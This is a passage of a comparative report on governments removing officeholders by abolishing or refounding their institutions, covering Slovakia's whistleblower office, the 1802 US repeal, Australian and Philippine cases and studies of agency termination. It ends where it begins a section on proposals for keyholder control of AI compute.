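Financial pressure had a quicker effect. The EU's post-pandemic recovery fund pays member states in instalments once they have carried out agreed reforms. Slovakia had established the whistleblower office with this money, and the office said that the country had committed to keeping it functioning and independent. On 12 February the deputy prime minister's office announced that the EU committee responsible for the last formal step had not yet put Slovakia's sixth payment, worth €590 million, on its agenda. TASR's *UOO* (2026) reported that the changes to the office were given as the reason, and that the Commission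 intended to wait for the Constitutional Court's decision.

This made the suspension much more expensive for the government. It could have waited for the court to rule in a case that its interior ministry expected to win, but it would have gone without €590 million until then, and it could not speed up the ruling.

On 4 March, the cabinet agreed to repeal the law. Ščepánová reports in *Government to Scrap Controversial Whistleblower Office Reform* that Fico said he did not want to wait for the court and called the law a "legislative corpse". Parliament repealed it on 17 March, and the European Parliament welcomed the repeal in its May resolution. The campaign group Whistleblowing International Network wrote in *Slovakia U-Turns as EU Enforcement and Civil Society Prevail* (2026) that the repeal opened the way for the payment.

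### Court, money or protest

The law set off protests across the country, according to International IDEA's *Slovakia* (2025). The president, the prosecutor general and the ombudsman also objected. The coalition still passed the law twice in four days. Public opposition may have helped soften some clauses, but it did not save the office on its own.

Only the court prevented the closure on 1 January, but its order does not fully explain the repeal, because the government kept the suspended law for eleven weeks. Fico justified the repeal by saying that the law had no effect, but that had been just as true in December. The main change by March was the delayed payment, which had become public three weeks before the cabinet's decision. The timing strongly suggests that money led to the repeal, though Fico's remarks do not confirm it.

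Those involved tend to credit their own side. The Whistleblowing International Network, which had campaigned against the law, credited the Commission and civil society. The opposition party Progressive Slovakia first cited the suspension it had requested and then mentioned the EU, according to TASR's *PS* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because the court and the Commission did different things.

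Without the suspension, the office would have closed a month before the Commission's formal letter. The prospect of losing €590 million might still have forced the government to back down, but parliament would then have had to recreate the office and decide whether Dlugošová should return. It could have satisfied the Commission with an independent office under someone else. Without the threat to the money, the government would have had little reason to back down before the judgment. The protests mattered mostly through the court case, which opposition members brought, and through the EU institutions, which campaigners pressed to act.

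Funding conditions can restrain a government only while it has money to lose, and only if the agreed reforms cover the body it wants to abolish. The recovery fund makes its last payments at the end of 2026. Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice, told Dlugošová in March that the Commission expects states to keep their commitments even after they have finished drawing EU funds. The Commission will need another way to enforce those commitments once the payments end. The European Parliament wants it to use a separate regulation that allows the EU to suspend other payments when breaches of the rule of law put its budget at risk.

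### The office after the repeal

Dlugošová was still in her post in June 2026, when the office presented some of its cases. It had received 335 reports in 2025, according to SITA's *Úrad na ochranu oznamovateľov prijal vlani 335 podnetov, predstavil vybrané prípady* (2026). The government has not promised to leave the office alone, and Fico said in March that he wanted to clear the table first and decide later how to organise the system.

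The dispute over police whistleblowers also continued. On 12 October Šutaj Eštok said he had written to the prosecutor general's office asking it to end the protection of a group of officers known as the *čurillovci* as soon as possible. He argued that the related criminal case was over and had been "made up". The whistleblower office replied that protection does not automatically end with a case and in such situations lasts for another three years, according to ta3's *ÚOO kritizuje ministra Šutaja Eštoka* (2026). The repealed law would have obliged prosecutors to review the officers' protection if their employer provided relevant information. Under that law, a temporary head appointed by the speaker might also have been running the whistleblower office when it replied to the minister.

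## Courts and commissions abolished in the United States, Australia and the Philippines

Slovakia's Constitutional Court kept Zuzana Dlugošová in her post without deciding whether parliament could lawfully have ended her term by abolishing her office. American politicians had argued over a similar question in 1802, when Congress abolished the courts of sixteen judges who held their posts for life. The US Supreme Court could have answered the question a year later but avoided it. The question arose in Australia in 1989 over a single judge. Judges in the Philippines have developed a test to distinguish a genuine abolition from a disguised dismissal, and in 2000 they used it to order the reinstatement of three police commissioners.

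### Sixteen life posts in Adams's last weeks

The US constitution set up only the Supreme Court and let Congress decide whether to create other federal courts. Federal judges at every level hold office "during good behaviour", which in practice means for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. In 1789 Congress created circuit courts, the main federal trial courts, but gave them no judges of their own. Supreme Court justices had to travel between them and sit with the local district judge, a duty known as circuit riding. The justices disliked the journeys and worried about hearing appeals in cases they had already tried.

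President John Adams's Federalists lost the 1800 election to Thomas Jefferson's Republicans. On 13 February 1801, less than three weeks before his term ended, Adams signed an act that ended circuit riding by Supreme Court justices and created sixteen circuit judgeships, as the Federal Judicial Center explains in *The Judiciary Act of 1801*. He filled the new posts just before he left, and his opponents called the appointees "midnight judges". The justices had long complained about circuit riding, and Congress already had a version of the bill before the election, but the reform also let the defeated Federalists appoint sixteen judges for life.

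Jefferson ordered a count of federal cases so that Congress could decide whether the country needed the extra judges. On 8 March 1802 Congress repealed the 1801 act. A second act in April sent the justices back to riding circuit and cancelled the Supreme Court's next term, which some people saw as a way to prevent a ruling on the repeal. The judges who lost their posts asked Congress for other judicial work and their salaries, but it took no action.

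In New Hampshire, one of the circuit judges, Jeremiah Smith, had taken over the work of John Pickering, a district judge whose mental illness and alcoholism had left him unable to do it. When the repeal abolished Smith's post, Pickering went back to the bench, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Debates on the Federal Judiciary*. Congress then had to impeach him, and the Senate removed him in March 1804.

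### Whether a judge can outlast the office

*Senate Debate on the Repeal of the Judiciary Act of 1801* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints speeches from both sides. John Breckinridge of Kentucky, who proposed the repeal, started from the constitution's wording, which lets Congress establish lower courts "from time to time". He thought it would be a paradox if one Congress could create a court that a later Congress with equal powers could not abolish. He acknowledged that judges keep their office during good behaviour, but argued that nobody can behave well or badly in an office that no longer exists. He called the office the substance and the judge its shadow. He also doubted that America would ever need 38 federal judges.

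Stevens Mason of Virginia challenged the other side's view that every lower-court judge held office for life. Suppose, he argued, that Congress set up special courts for three to five years to settle land claims. On that view, their judges could laugh at anyone who told them their time was up.

Uriah Tracy, a Federalist from Connecticut, accepted that Congress could change the court system as long as the judges stayed independent. But if a majority could remove judges by repealing a law, he argued, they would be "in the worst state of dependence" on the body they most needed to check. His example was a legislature that makes an act criminal after someone has committed it. Short of revolution, that person's only protection would be a judge willing to declare the law void.

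The voting rules support Tracy's argument. Removing a judge by impeachment takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, whereas abolishing a court takes a simple majority in each house. A majority that can remove a judge by abolishing the court has little reason to seek two thirds. The encyclopedia entry *Judiciary Acts of 1801 and 1802* concludes from these voting rules that the Federalists probably had the better argument.

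The two sides agreed on more than their speeches suggest. Tracy did not claim that Congress had to keep every court forever, and Breckinridge allowed that the judges might still have a right to their salaries, a question he left to the courts. They disagreed about whether Congress had to keep a judge in office after closing the judge's court. Neither Breckinridge's point about the wording nor Mason's example settles that. The end date of a temporary court is set before any judge joins it, so closing it on schedule is not a response to its judges' decisions. But a repeal in the middle of a judge's tenure can be a response to the judge's decisions or to who appointed the judge.

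### A debt case reaches the Supreme Court

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Stuart v. Laird* (1803) began as a private dispute. In December 1801 John Laird won a judgment against Hugh Stuart in a Virginia court that the 1801 act had created. To enforce it, a marshal seized seven enslaved people from Stuart and took a bond for their delivery on the day of sale, but Stuart did not deliver them. By the time Laird asked for judgment on the bond, the repeal had abolished that court, so he went to its replacement, where Chief Justice John Marshall was sitting as a circuit judge.

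Stuart's lawyer, Charles Lee, argued that the replacement court had no power over the case because the old court still legally existed. In his view, Congress could change a court's powers but could not abolish one if this deprived a judge of office. He answered the objection that the Federalists had themselves abolished circuit courts in 1801 by pointing out that their act had put no judge out of office, whereas the repeal "strikes off sixteen judges at a stroke". Lee also argued that Supreme Court justices could not sit as circuit judges unless the president separately appointed them to those courts.

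Laird's lawyer, Gantt, answered that Congress could move a lawsuit from one court to another, and that whether the old judges had lost their offices had nothing to do with a debt. He added that abolishing a court did not necessarily end its judges' offices, because Congress could give the judges new duties. The justices could have used this argument to uphold both the reorganisation and the judges' tenure.

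The Court ruled on the narrower argument. In a short opinion, Justice William Paterson held that Congress may create lower courts and transfer cases between them, and that years of practice had settled the justices' right to ride circuit. He did not mention the sixteen judges. Marshall took no part because he had tried the case in the lower court.

In their 2013 introduction to *Stuart v. Laird*, Gillman and colleagues stress that the justices did not decide whether Congress could repeal the 1801 act. By ruling only on the transfer, the Court avoided its most serious potential conflict with the Republicans. The justices had already weakened their position by returning to circuit riding. They had discussed this in letters, and only Samuel Chase thought they should refuse.

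Chase condemned the abolition to a Maryland grand jury in May 1803. Jefferson read the speech and asked a Republican leader in Congress whether it should go unpunished. The House impeached Chase, and one of its eight charges concerned the speech. The Senate acquitted him, but other judges had seen that criticising the abolition could lead to impeachment.

*Stuart v. Laird* is therefore weak authority for the claim that Congress can remove a judge by abolishing a court. The repeal still succeeded politically. The legal challenges ended with the judgment, and Congress did not create a new tier of circuit judges until 1869.

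### The Commerce Court closes and its judges stay

A century later, Congress closed a court in the way Gantt had suggested. The Commerce Court, which opened after an act of June 1910, heard challenges to orders from the commission that regulated the railways. Its five judges served there for up to five years. President William Howard Taft appointed each of them to a federal appeals court at the same time, so that they would still have a seat when their Commerce Court terms ended, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913*.

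The court made enemies quickly. It reversed many of the commission's orders, and the Supreme Court overturned many of the court's decisions. The House impeached one of the court's judges, Robert Archbald, in July 1912. Within a month Congress voted to abolish the court, but Taft vetoed the bill. Congress voted again in October 1913, this time with President Woodrow Wilson's support, and the court closed on 31 December. Its pending cases went to the district courts.

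A majority of the House and a large minority of the Senate opposed keeping the judges, but the final act let them remain on the federal bench during good behaviour. The Senate had already removed Archbald that January. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Donegan v. Dyson* (1925) that the act preserved the powers the judges could exercise when the chief justice assigned them to other courts.

Congress abolished the unpopular court by ordinary law and separately removed Archbald, the accused judge, by impeachment, without penalizing the other judges. This was easy to arrange because each judge already had another post. A regulator's president usually has no such post to move to unless the law provides one.

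The 1913 act shows that a legislature can close a court it considers a failure and still keep the court's life-tenured judges. It does not prove that Congress had to keep them. The opposition in the House shows that many members thought they were free to remove the judges, and no court had to rule on the point.

### Justice Staples

Australia's Conciliation and Arbitration Commission settled disputes between unions and employers. Its senior members had tenure much like that of judges, and the government could remove one only if both houses of parliament requested it on the grounds of proved misbehaviour or incapacity. In March 1989 a new law replaced the commission with the Australian Industrial Relations Commission, which took over its main work. The government appointed every available member of the old commission to the new one except Justice James Staples.

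Staples had joined the old commission in 1975. He was outspoken, and its presidents had given him little or no work for years. Parliament had never found him guilty of misbehaviour or incapable of doing the job. The government would have had to make a public case against him and win a vote in each house to remove him from the old commission, but it could keep him off the new one by not appointing him.

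Michael Kirby, a senior Australian judge who had once served on the old commission, criticised the omission and later wrote more generally about abolished courts. He argued that a government that replaces a court or tribunal whose members have judicial tenure should offer them places on the new body or equivalent posts elsewhere, because otherwise it could use any reorganisation to drop a judge it dislikes.

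The government's choice can be defended on the ground that the commission was a tribunal rather than a court, and depended on unions and employers accepting its members as arbitrators. A member who cannot usefully hear cases is a burden on a new institution. But if Staples was unfit to serve, the law already had a procedure for establishing that. The reorganisation cannot explain why he lost his place, since all his available colleagues kept theirs. In the American repeal, by contrast, every judge lost office, so Congress could at least say that it had singled out nobody.

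A joint committee of the Australian parliament examined the tenure of tribunal members later in 1989. Staples never sat on the new commission.

### The good-faith test in the Philippines

The Philippine constitution forbids the removal of civil servants, including members of commissions, except for cause provided by law. Congress may still abolish an office that it created, which ends the holder's right to the post. Drawing on its earlier decisions, the Supreme Court of the Philippines explained in *Canonizado vs. Aguirre* (2000) that an abolition must be made in good faith, usually to save money or make the administration work better. If a legislature abolishes an office for political reasons or to defeat security of tenure, the abolition is void from the start.

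The judges did not set the test out as a checklist, but their reasoning can be put as five questions:

1. Did the legislature end the office, or did it only declare the post vacant or the holder's term expired?
2. Are the duties of the new office substantially different from those of the old one?
3. Did the organisation itself change, for example through fewer posts, merged offices or new lines of authority?
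4. Do the facts support the reason given? A claim to be saving money fails if the government has ample funds.
5. Is there evidence of political or personal motives, or of a wish to get round security of tenure?

The second question often decides the case, because the judges treat similar duties as a sign of bad faith. In 1991 they applied it to the Philippine General Hospital, whose governing university had replaced the post of director with that of "Medical Center Director" in a restructuring. The two jobs were basically the same, so the old director kept his right to the post. The EU's court used similar reasoning when it found that András Jóri's office and its successor had essentially the same tasks.

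The judges dealt with the first question the same year in *Mayor v. Macaraig*. Congress had reformed the National Labor Relations Commission in 1989 and declared its commissioners' posts vacant, citing a need to make the leadership more professional. The judges held that the legislature may abolish an office, but that declaring it vacant is a removal without cause.

### Almost every lower court at once

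The largest Philippine case came before these refinements. In August 1981, President Ferdinand Marcos, who had ruled under martial law until that January, signed the Judiciary Reorganization Act. It abolished almost every court below the Supreme Court and set up new ones. Sitting judges would lose office when the change took effect. Gualberto de la Llana, a city court judge, and seven other judges and lawyers challenged the act.

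The Supreme Court of the Philippines upheld the abolition of lower courts in *De la Llana vs. Alba* (1982). The constitution then in force let the legislature organise the lower courts, but it also protected judges' tenure and let only the Supreme Court remove them. According to Jur.ph's *Case Summary (G.R. No. 57883)*, the court reconciled the two clauses by treating the abolition of a court as different from disciplining a judge, so the legislature's power to organise courts did not interfere with the Supreme Court's power to remove judges. Breckinridge had reached a similar conclusion in the US Senate 180 years earlier.

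The act clearly passes on the first of the five questions, since it expressly abolished the courts. It does fairly well on the third, because it combined several specialised courts with the general trial courts. The judges also accepted the government's reason, finding a pressing and urgent need for a major reorganisation, according to the legal website Chan Robles.

The second question is much harder for the government. The new courts had different names but tried the same kinds of criminal and civil cases, and a judge of an old trial court could have moved to a new one without learning a new job. If the judges deciding the case had compared duties as closely as they later did for the hospital director, they would have needed a better explanation of why the incumbents had to leave.

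The evidence of motive was at best mixed. The act did not single out particular judges, and the majority expected the government to reappoint those with good records. But Marcos had the power to choose the new judges, so every incumbent who wanted to stay had a reason to please him, at least until he had chosen.

The Court was also badly placed to judge Marcos's good faith, since he had appointed all its members. Chief Justice Enrique Fernando, who wrote the judgment, had co-chaired the committee whose proposals became the act. His colleagues may have been sincere about the delays in the lower courts, but an independent observer could hardly treat their finding of good faith as a strong check on the government.

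### A police commission that stayed the same

*Canonizado* concerned the National Police Commission, which controls the Philippine police. The three petitioners, Alexis Canonizado, Edgar Dula Torres and Rogelio Pureza, were commissioners with six-year terms. Section 8 of a police reform act that took effect on 6 March 1998 declared the current commissioners' terms expired.

Section 8 also barred the commissioners from returning, except that the president could reappoint those who had served less than two years of their terms for up to two more years. President Fidel Ramos reappointed a fourth commissioner, Jose Percival Adiong, but not Pureza, who had served only 14 months. Ramos appointed one new commissioner five days after the act took effect, and his successor, Joseph Estrada, added two more on 30 June.

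The government argued that Congress had by implication abolished the old commission and created a more civilian one. It relied on the following changes:

| Feature | Before 1998 | After the act | The judges' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Part of the interior department | Attached to the department for policy and coordination | A similar change had not created a new body in the 1991 labour case |
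| Members | Chair and four regular commissioners | The same, plus the police chief | Composition substantially identical |
| Power over the police | Administrative control | Administrative control and operational supervision | Control already includes supervision |

The act also reserved three of the regular seats for civilians who had never served in the police or military and required at least one commissioner to be a woman. All fifteen judges agreed that these changes did not create a new office. The commission still made rules for the police, audited their work and heard disciplinary appeals. It had no fewer members than before, and Congress had not merged it with another body. Congress had instead reorganised the police force, a separate body that the commission supervised.

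The government therefore failed the first three questions. The judges did not need to determine why Congress wanted the commissioners gone, because there was no genuine abolition for good faith to justify. They struck down only section 8 and did not rule on the new membership rules, so Congress could keep its reform but could not use it to remove the sitting commissioners.

### Putting the commissioners back

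The judges ordered all three men reinstated with full back pay. They rejected the objection that other people now held the seats, reasoning that an illegally dismissed official's position never becomes vacant and that nobody can validly fill a position that is not vacant. The replacements' appointments were therefore void.

Hungary had raised a similar objection to restoring Jóri. Philippine law avoids this problem by holding that the successor never had a term to protect. Early removal is therefore less useful to a government, because its own appointees lose their seats when a court strikes down the law.

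The rule is hard on replacements who accepted their posts in good faith. In *Canonizado vs. Aguirre* (2001), the government asked the Supreme Court of the Philippines to reconsider its decision, objecting that two of the replacements had not been parties to the case. The court answered that both had taken office more than two months after it received the petition, must have known about it, and could have asked to join. All four commissioners appointed under the 1998 act had to leave. Adiong could then return to serve out his original term, as he had asked to do even though he was formally on the government's side in the case.

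The government also claimed that Canonizado had given up his old post by becoming head of the police's internal affairs service while the case was pending. The judges disagreed because an unconstitutional law had forced him out, he had sued within weeks, and he had a right to work in the meantime. He only had to resign from the second job before resuming the first. If taking another job forfeited the old post, a government could defeat many claims by waiting until the officials needed another income.

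Finally, the government asked to pay the commissioners instead of reinstating them. The judges had allowed this in *Mayor v. Macaraig*, where they ordered that removed labour commissioners be paid for their unexpired terms so that the serving ones could stay. But those removed commissioners had requested payment as an alternative to reinstatement, whereas Canonizado and his colleagues had asked only for their posts. Whether the public gets its independent regulator back can therefore depend on what the removed officials request.

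The resolution came on 15 February 2001, almost three years after the removals. It still had some practical value, because Canonizado had less than a year of his term left and the other two petitioners had nearly two years. The judges did not say whether the replacements' decisions would stand. Courts commonly uphold the acts of officials whose appointments are later found invalid, because the public has relied on those acts, so reinstatement does not usually undo what the successors did.

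### How a government can pass the test

A government that wants to remove commissioners could use the 2000 judgment as a guide to drafting the law. If Congress had cut the police commission to three regular members, merged it with another police body and moved disciplinary appeals elsewhere, the judges would have found the signs of reorganisation that were missing in 1998, even if its only aim had been to remove Canonizado. In Hungary, the Constitutional Court accepted a few extra tasks as enough to justify ending Lajos Erményi's term early.

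The good-faith requirement should bar such a scheme, but motive is hard to prove. Philippine judges often infer bad faith from unchanged duties, so a drafter who changes the duties also removes the best evidence of motive. Other evidence may remain, such as a bar on reappointment, a minister's remarks or a law passed soon after an unpopular decision. Judges who rely on such evidence have to question the legislature's sincerity, which many would rather avoid.

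Even when courts apply the test honestly, it can give too little protection. If the abolition is genuine, the official leaves, even if the new law could easily have given them a place. The abolition of the Commerce Court would very likely have passed as genuine, since Congress ended the court and divided its work among others. Its judges stayed on the bench because the act provided for them.

The result also depends on how free the judges are to rule against the government. *Canonizado* was an easier case because the president who had signed the act was out of office by 2000 and the ruling affected only a handful of seats on one commission. Ruling for the judges in *De la Llana* would have stopped a powerful president from rebuilding the whole judiciary. Ruling for the sixteen American judges would have challenged a Congress that had just cancelled a Supreme Court term.

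Article VIII of the 1987 Philippine constitution, drafted after Marcos fell in 1986, forbids any law that reorganises the judiciary in a way that undermines its members' security of tenure. The clause does not cover commissions, so officials like Canonizado still have to show that the abolition of their office was not genuine.

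## What the cases share and where they differ

In the thirteen disputes below, only the Philippine police commissioners and the two Spanish telecoms regulators got their posts back after being removed. Zuzana Dlugošová kept her post in Slovakia because a court acted before her office closed. A dash means that a point does not apply or is uncertain.

| Case | Form | Vote to effect | Term left | Did the tasks continue? | Who chose the successors | Court response | What the official received |
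|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US circuit judges, 1802 | Courts abolished, cases moved | — | Life | Yes, in other courts | Nobody; existing judges took over | Transfer of cases upheld; no ruling on the posts | Nothing |
| Philippine lower courts, 1981 | Replacement | — | Until retirement | Largely | President | Upheld | A chance of reappointment |
| Justice Staples, Australia, 1989 | Replacement | — | Tenure like a judge's | Yes | Government | — | No seat on the new body |
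| Philippine police commission, 1998 | Terms declared expired | — | 3 to 5 years | Yes | President | Clause void | Posts and back pay |
| Hungarian data protection supervisor, 2011 | Replacement | 2 days | 2 years 9 months | Yes | President, on the prime minister's proposal | Unlawful (EU court) | No return |
| Hungarian Supreme Court president, 2011 | Renaming | 2 days | 3 years 6 months | Yes, with additions | Parliament | Unlawful (Strasbourg) | €70,000 and costs |
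| Spanish telecoms regulators, 2013 | Merger | 125 days | 3 years 7 months | Yes | Government | Unlawful (EU court, then Supreme Court) | Back pay and new seats |
| Supreme Court of Ukraine, 2016 | Renaming, with a competition for seats | About 18 months | Indefinite | Yes, with additions | Open competition | Unlawful (Constitutional Court, Strasbourg) | Compensation |
| Georgian State Inspector, 2021 | Splitting | 61 days | 3 years 4 months | Yes | Parliament | Suspension refused; removal partly unconstitutional | A right to a post or compensation; no return |
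| Polish broadcasters, 2023 | Liquidation | No law passed | — | Yes | Culture minister | Unlawful (Constitutional Tribunal); most registry courts accepted it | No return |
| Slovak broadcaster, 2024 | Replacement | Under a month | About 3 years | Yes | Council named by government and parliament | Suspension refused; case pending | No return |
| South Korean broadcasting regulator, 2025 | Replacement | 4 days | About 10 months | Yes, with additions | President and Assembly | Accepted for full review | No return |
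| Slovak whistleblower office, 2025 | Replacement | 20 days planned | Over 2 years | Would have, with an addition | Speaker, for a temporary head | Suspended in advance | Kept her post |

The institution's work continued in twelve of these disputes and would have continued in the thirteenth, so continuity cannot explain why courts condemned some changes and upheld others. Among officials with fixed terms whose dates are known, all but one lost, or stood to lose, more than two years. The exception, Lee Jin-sook in South Korea, lost about ten months. A government can replace an official whose term is about to end by waiting, so refounding is most useful when the term still has years to run.

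The officeholders who returned took seats on bodies with several members, and none returned as the head of an institution. But two successful disputes are too few to establish a rule.

### Speed and the chance of a suspension

The two-day figures for Hungary start from the vote on the constitutional provisions that ended the terms of András Jóri and András Baka, but the rest of the reform took longer. Parliament had adopted the new data protection act in July 2011, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, so Jóri knew for more than five months that his office would close.

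Spain and Ukraine left the most time between the vote and the change, yet courts ruled against both, so a slow change is not necessarily lawful. Speed matters mainly because a fast change can take effect before a court acts. Slovakia's Constitutional Court suspended the whistleblower law seven days after the opposition's petition, 13 days before the office would have closed. At the same pace, a South Korean court order would have come after the regulator had been abolished.

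Having enough time does not ensure that a court will stop the government, however. Georgia's court had about two months but refused a suspension the day before the closure. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal issued an order before the minister acted, but the government did not accept the Tribunal's authority and went ahead. The Slovak order worked because the judges had time to issue it, were willing to do so and could rely on the government to obey.

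### Years between a removal and a remedy

A quick judgment does not guarantee that an officeholder will get the post back. Georgia's Constitutional Court ruled less than nine months after Londa Toloraia lost her post, sooner than the courts that ruled for Jóri, Baka and the Spanish regulators, but it allowed compensation instead of a post. The Spanish Supreme Court took more than three years, but it ordered the state to return the two regulators to their posts.

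Whether officials returned to office depended more on what the court ordered than on how quickly it ruled. Officials returned in Spain and the Philippines, where courts ordered their reinstatement, though the two Spaniards waited another eight months for their seats.

### What outside institutions can do

Courts outside the country matter most when a majority writes a removal into the constitution, as Hungary's did for Jóri and Baka, because the majority cannot stop those courts from reviewing it. No comparable court was available in the disputes in the United States, Australia, the Philippines and South Korea.

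Outside institutions are slow to act even when warned. On 29 December 2011, two days before Jóri's last day in office, the Hungarian civil liberties group TASZ wrote to Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner. Its *Letter to Viviane Reding* (2011) listed heads of institutions who had lost their posts early, mostly because parliament had changed the laws governing those institutions. The list included three parliamentary commissioners and members of the broadcasting board, and TASZ warned that the Supreme Court's president was next. The European Commission sent its first formal letter to Hungary 19 days later, when Jóri's successor was already in office.

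Timing can also prevent the Commission from suing. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in Jóri's case that an action is inadmissible if the alleged breach no longer has any effect once the Commission's deadline for compliance has passed. Hungary's deadline was 7 April 2012, more than three months after the removal. Jóri's term still had well over two years to run, so his case could go ahead. If a government removed a supervisor in the last few weeks of a term, the term might end before the Commission's deadline, and the Court might never rule on the removal.

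Outside rulings can protect the next official, as Attila Péterfalvi's position in 2026 shows. Financial pressure can work sooner than such rulings, as it probably did in Slovakia.

### How often agencies end

These thirteen disputes, from ten countries over more than two centuries, became known because somebody went to court, protested or made a speech. They are not a random sample, so they are not evidence of how common hostile refoundings are. Political scientists have counted closures more systematically, first in the United States and then in Britain.

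Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study of government agencies favoured survivors, because its sample left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies in the sample had ended, which supported the view, once held by many American scholars, that agencies are almost immortal.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by including every agency created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the US government's official manual, except advisory bodies and a few other types. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by December 31, 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

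He then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies a surviving agency's risk of ending in the next year. His main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, with an average risk of about 4 percent a year. The risk was 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began, which would raise 4 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. It more than tripled when control of both passed completely from one party to the other.

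Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive had created on its own. Lewis notes that the government rarely gives up the work of an agency it closes. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the transport department took over its remaining tasks.

### The British results

One might expect a change of government to matter even more in Britain, where one party usually controls both the government and Parliament and no separately elected president can block a closure. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, used a Cox model to test this on 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008. They identified bodies that had disappeared from annual government directories, checked these possible closures against parliamentary and press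 records, and counted 420 closures.

The researchers found that a body's risk of ending was practically the same whether the government of the day was politically close to the one that had created it or far from it. Right-wing governments closed more bodies overall, at least when public debt was not very high, but they did not single out those their opponents had set up. Regulators' annual risk of ending was about half that of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Non-ministerial departments and bodies with executive powers had a 46 percent lower risk than purely advisory ones.

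The British figures imply a closure rate of about 7 percent a year, nearly twice the American one, but the two studies counted different things. Lewis left out agencies that only changed their names or moved whole into a larger organisation. Greasley and Hanretty included renamings, mergers and replacements, because a body that loses its name also loses the reputation attached to it. Their definition is therefore closer to refounding.

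They offer three possible explanations for finding no effect from a change of government. British governments may not design public bodies to favour their own policies, which would give their opponents less reason to close them. Each party may fear that the other will retaliate when it returns to power. Or the bodies may adapt to a new government just enough to survive. The last explanation would be bad for independence, since it closely resembles prior compliance. Hostile closures could then be rare because officials had given in before a closure became necessary.

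Two later British studies reach different conclusions about the importance of politics. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues used survival models to study the closure of executive agencies, which carry out work for government departments, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when those agencies received a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close, and their replacements performed no better. O'Leary (2015) studied the large reduction in public bodies that the British government announced in 2010 and found that political turnover had no significant effect. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be listed for abolition or merger.

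Both results can be right. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies and measured the political distance between governments, whereas James and colleagues looked at individual ministers. A minister may want to build a reputation by closing an agency that a colleague from the same party created. Such closures would not show up as an effect of a change in the governing party.

Counting closures can also hide other ways of weakening an institution. The British Food Standards Agency survived in 2010 after reports that the new government might abolish it, but it lost its responsibility for food labelling, which a count of closures would miss. Bertelli and Sinclair (2016) looked separately at decisions about bodies' independence, organisation and tasks in a large British reorganisation. They concluded that studying survival alone had hidden all the influence of policy conflict between parties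 and agencies.

None of this research measures how often governments close a body to remove its head. Lewis, and Greasley and Hanretty, recorded when bodies ended, but not whether the closures cut short anyone's fixed term. Their counts show that closures are common, so a closure alone is weak evidence of hostility.

### Can hostile refoundings be recognised?

A sceptic could argue that nobody can tell a hostile refounding apart from honest reform. There are signs that help, but each of them misclassifies at least one case:

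| Sign of a removal | Case it gets wrong | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The successor does the same work | British Information Commissioner, 2025 | The work continued, but the incumbent became chair of the new body |
| The members' seats disappear | Apple and Pear Research Council, Britain, 2003 | Its industry had shrunk, and a critical review recommended a merger |
| A new majority closes a body its opponents set up | Office of the National Lottery, Britain, 1998 | Its director-general had already resigned after a libel case |
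| The change takes effect within days | Supreme Court of Ukraine | The reform took about 18 months and was still meant to replace judges |
| Nobody consulted the officeholder | Hungarian data protection supervisor | Hungary produced documents showing that it had consulted him |
| The government alone chooses the successors | South Korean broadcasting regulator | The law divided the seats between the president and the parties |
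| An eligibility rule fits one person | Georgian State Inspector | The law ended her term without any such rule |

The first three signs raise false alarms, and the last four miss removals. The Hungarian example is especially useful because consultation looks like good evidence of an honest process. The European Commission first complained that Hungary did not consult Jóri about the new data protection act. It dropped the complaint after Hungary supplied documents, but it continued to object to his removal.

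A sudden closure after an unpopular decision is suspicious, but institutions can survive such decisions. In 1991 Britain's new Independent Television Commission refused a licence to an existing broadcaster. Margaret Thatcher, whose government had passed the law that created the commission, wrote to the broadcaster's chairman that she was "heartbroken". The commission still lasted until 2003, when Ofcom took over its work and that of four other regulators.

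Even a fairly accurate sign will produce many false alarms if hostile closures are rare. Suppose that 21 of the 420 British closures, or one in twenty, had served to remove someone, and that a sign was present in all 21 and in a tenth of the other 399. The sign would then appear in about 61 closures, roughly two thirds of them innocent. The figures for hostile closures and for the sign are invented, but they show why a sign that seems convincing in a few famous disputes can mislead when people apply it to every reorganisation.

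Combining three questions works better: did the work continue, did the new body have a post that the incumbent could have filled, and did the law or the government deny them that post? The answer to all three is yes for Jóri, Baka, Toloraia and Lee. The British Information Commissioner kept his place, and the lottery regulator's director-general had already left. The Apple and Pear Research Council's work went to an existing council, so its members had no newly created posts to claim.

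This combination still misses the American repeal of 1802. Congress closed the circuit courts without creating new judgeships, so the answer to the second question is no. The repeal would count as an ordinary reorganisation, although it removed sixteen judges whom the majority's opponents had just appointed.

The three questions identify removals that a government could have avoided, but the sceptic is right that they cannot establish its motive. A government may even have a good reason for an avoidable removal, as Poland's government said it had when it took over broadcasters that the previous government had captured. But it must then defend the removal itself and cannot justify it by the need to reorganise.

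How much certainty about the government's motive is necessary depends on the remedy. Striking down a whole reform because of a mistaken suspicion could keep a bad institution in place for years. Letting the incumbent finish the term hinders an honest reformer much less, so it can be a reasonable requirement even when nobody can prove why the government wanted the change. The EU's court took this approach in Jóri's case.

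## Proposals for sharing the keys to AI compute

Attila Péterfalvi could take over András Jóri's powers on 1 January 2012 because companies, ministries and courts accept whoever the law names as supervisor. Some researchers have proposed a power over AI that would depend on a cryptographic secret as well as on the law. Developers train and run the largest AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, whose computing power is known as "compute". A chip or data centre would run certain workloads only with a signature from a compute key. Members of a keyholder body would hold the key, or shares of it, and decide when to sign.

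### How a chip would check a signature

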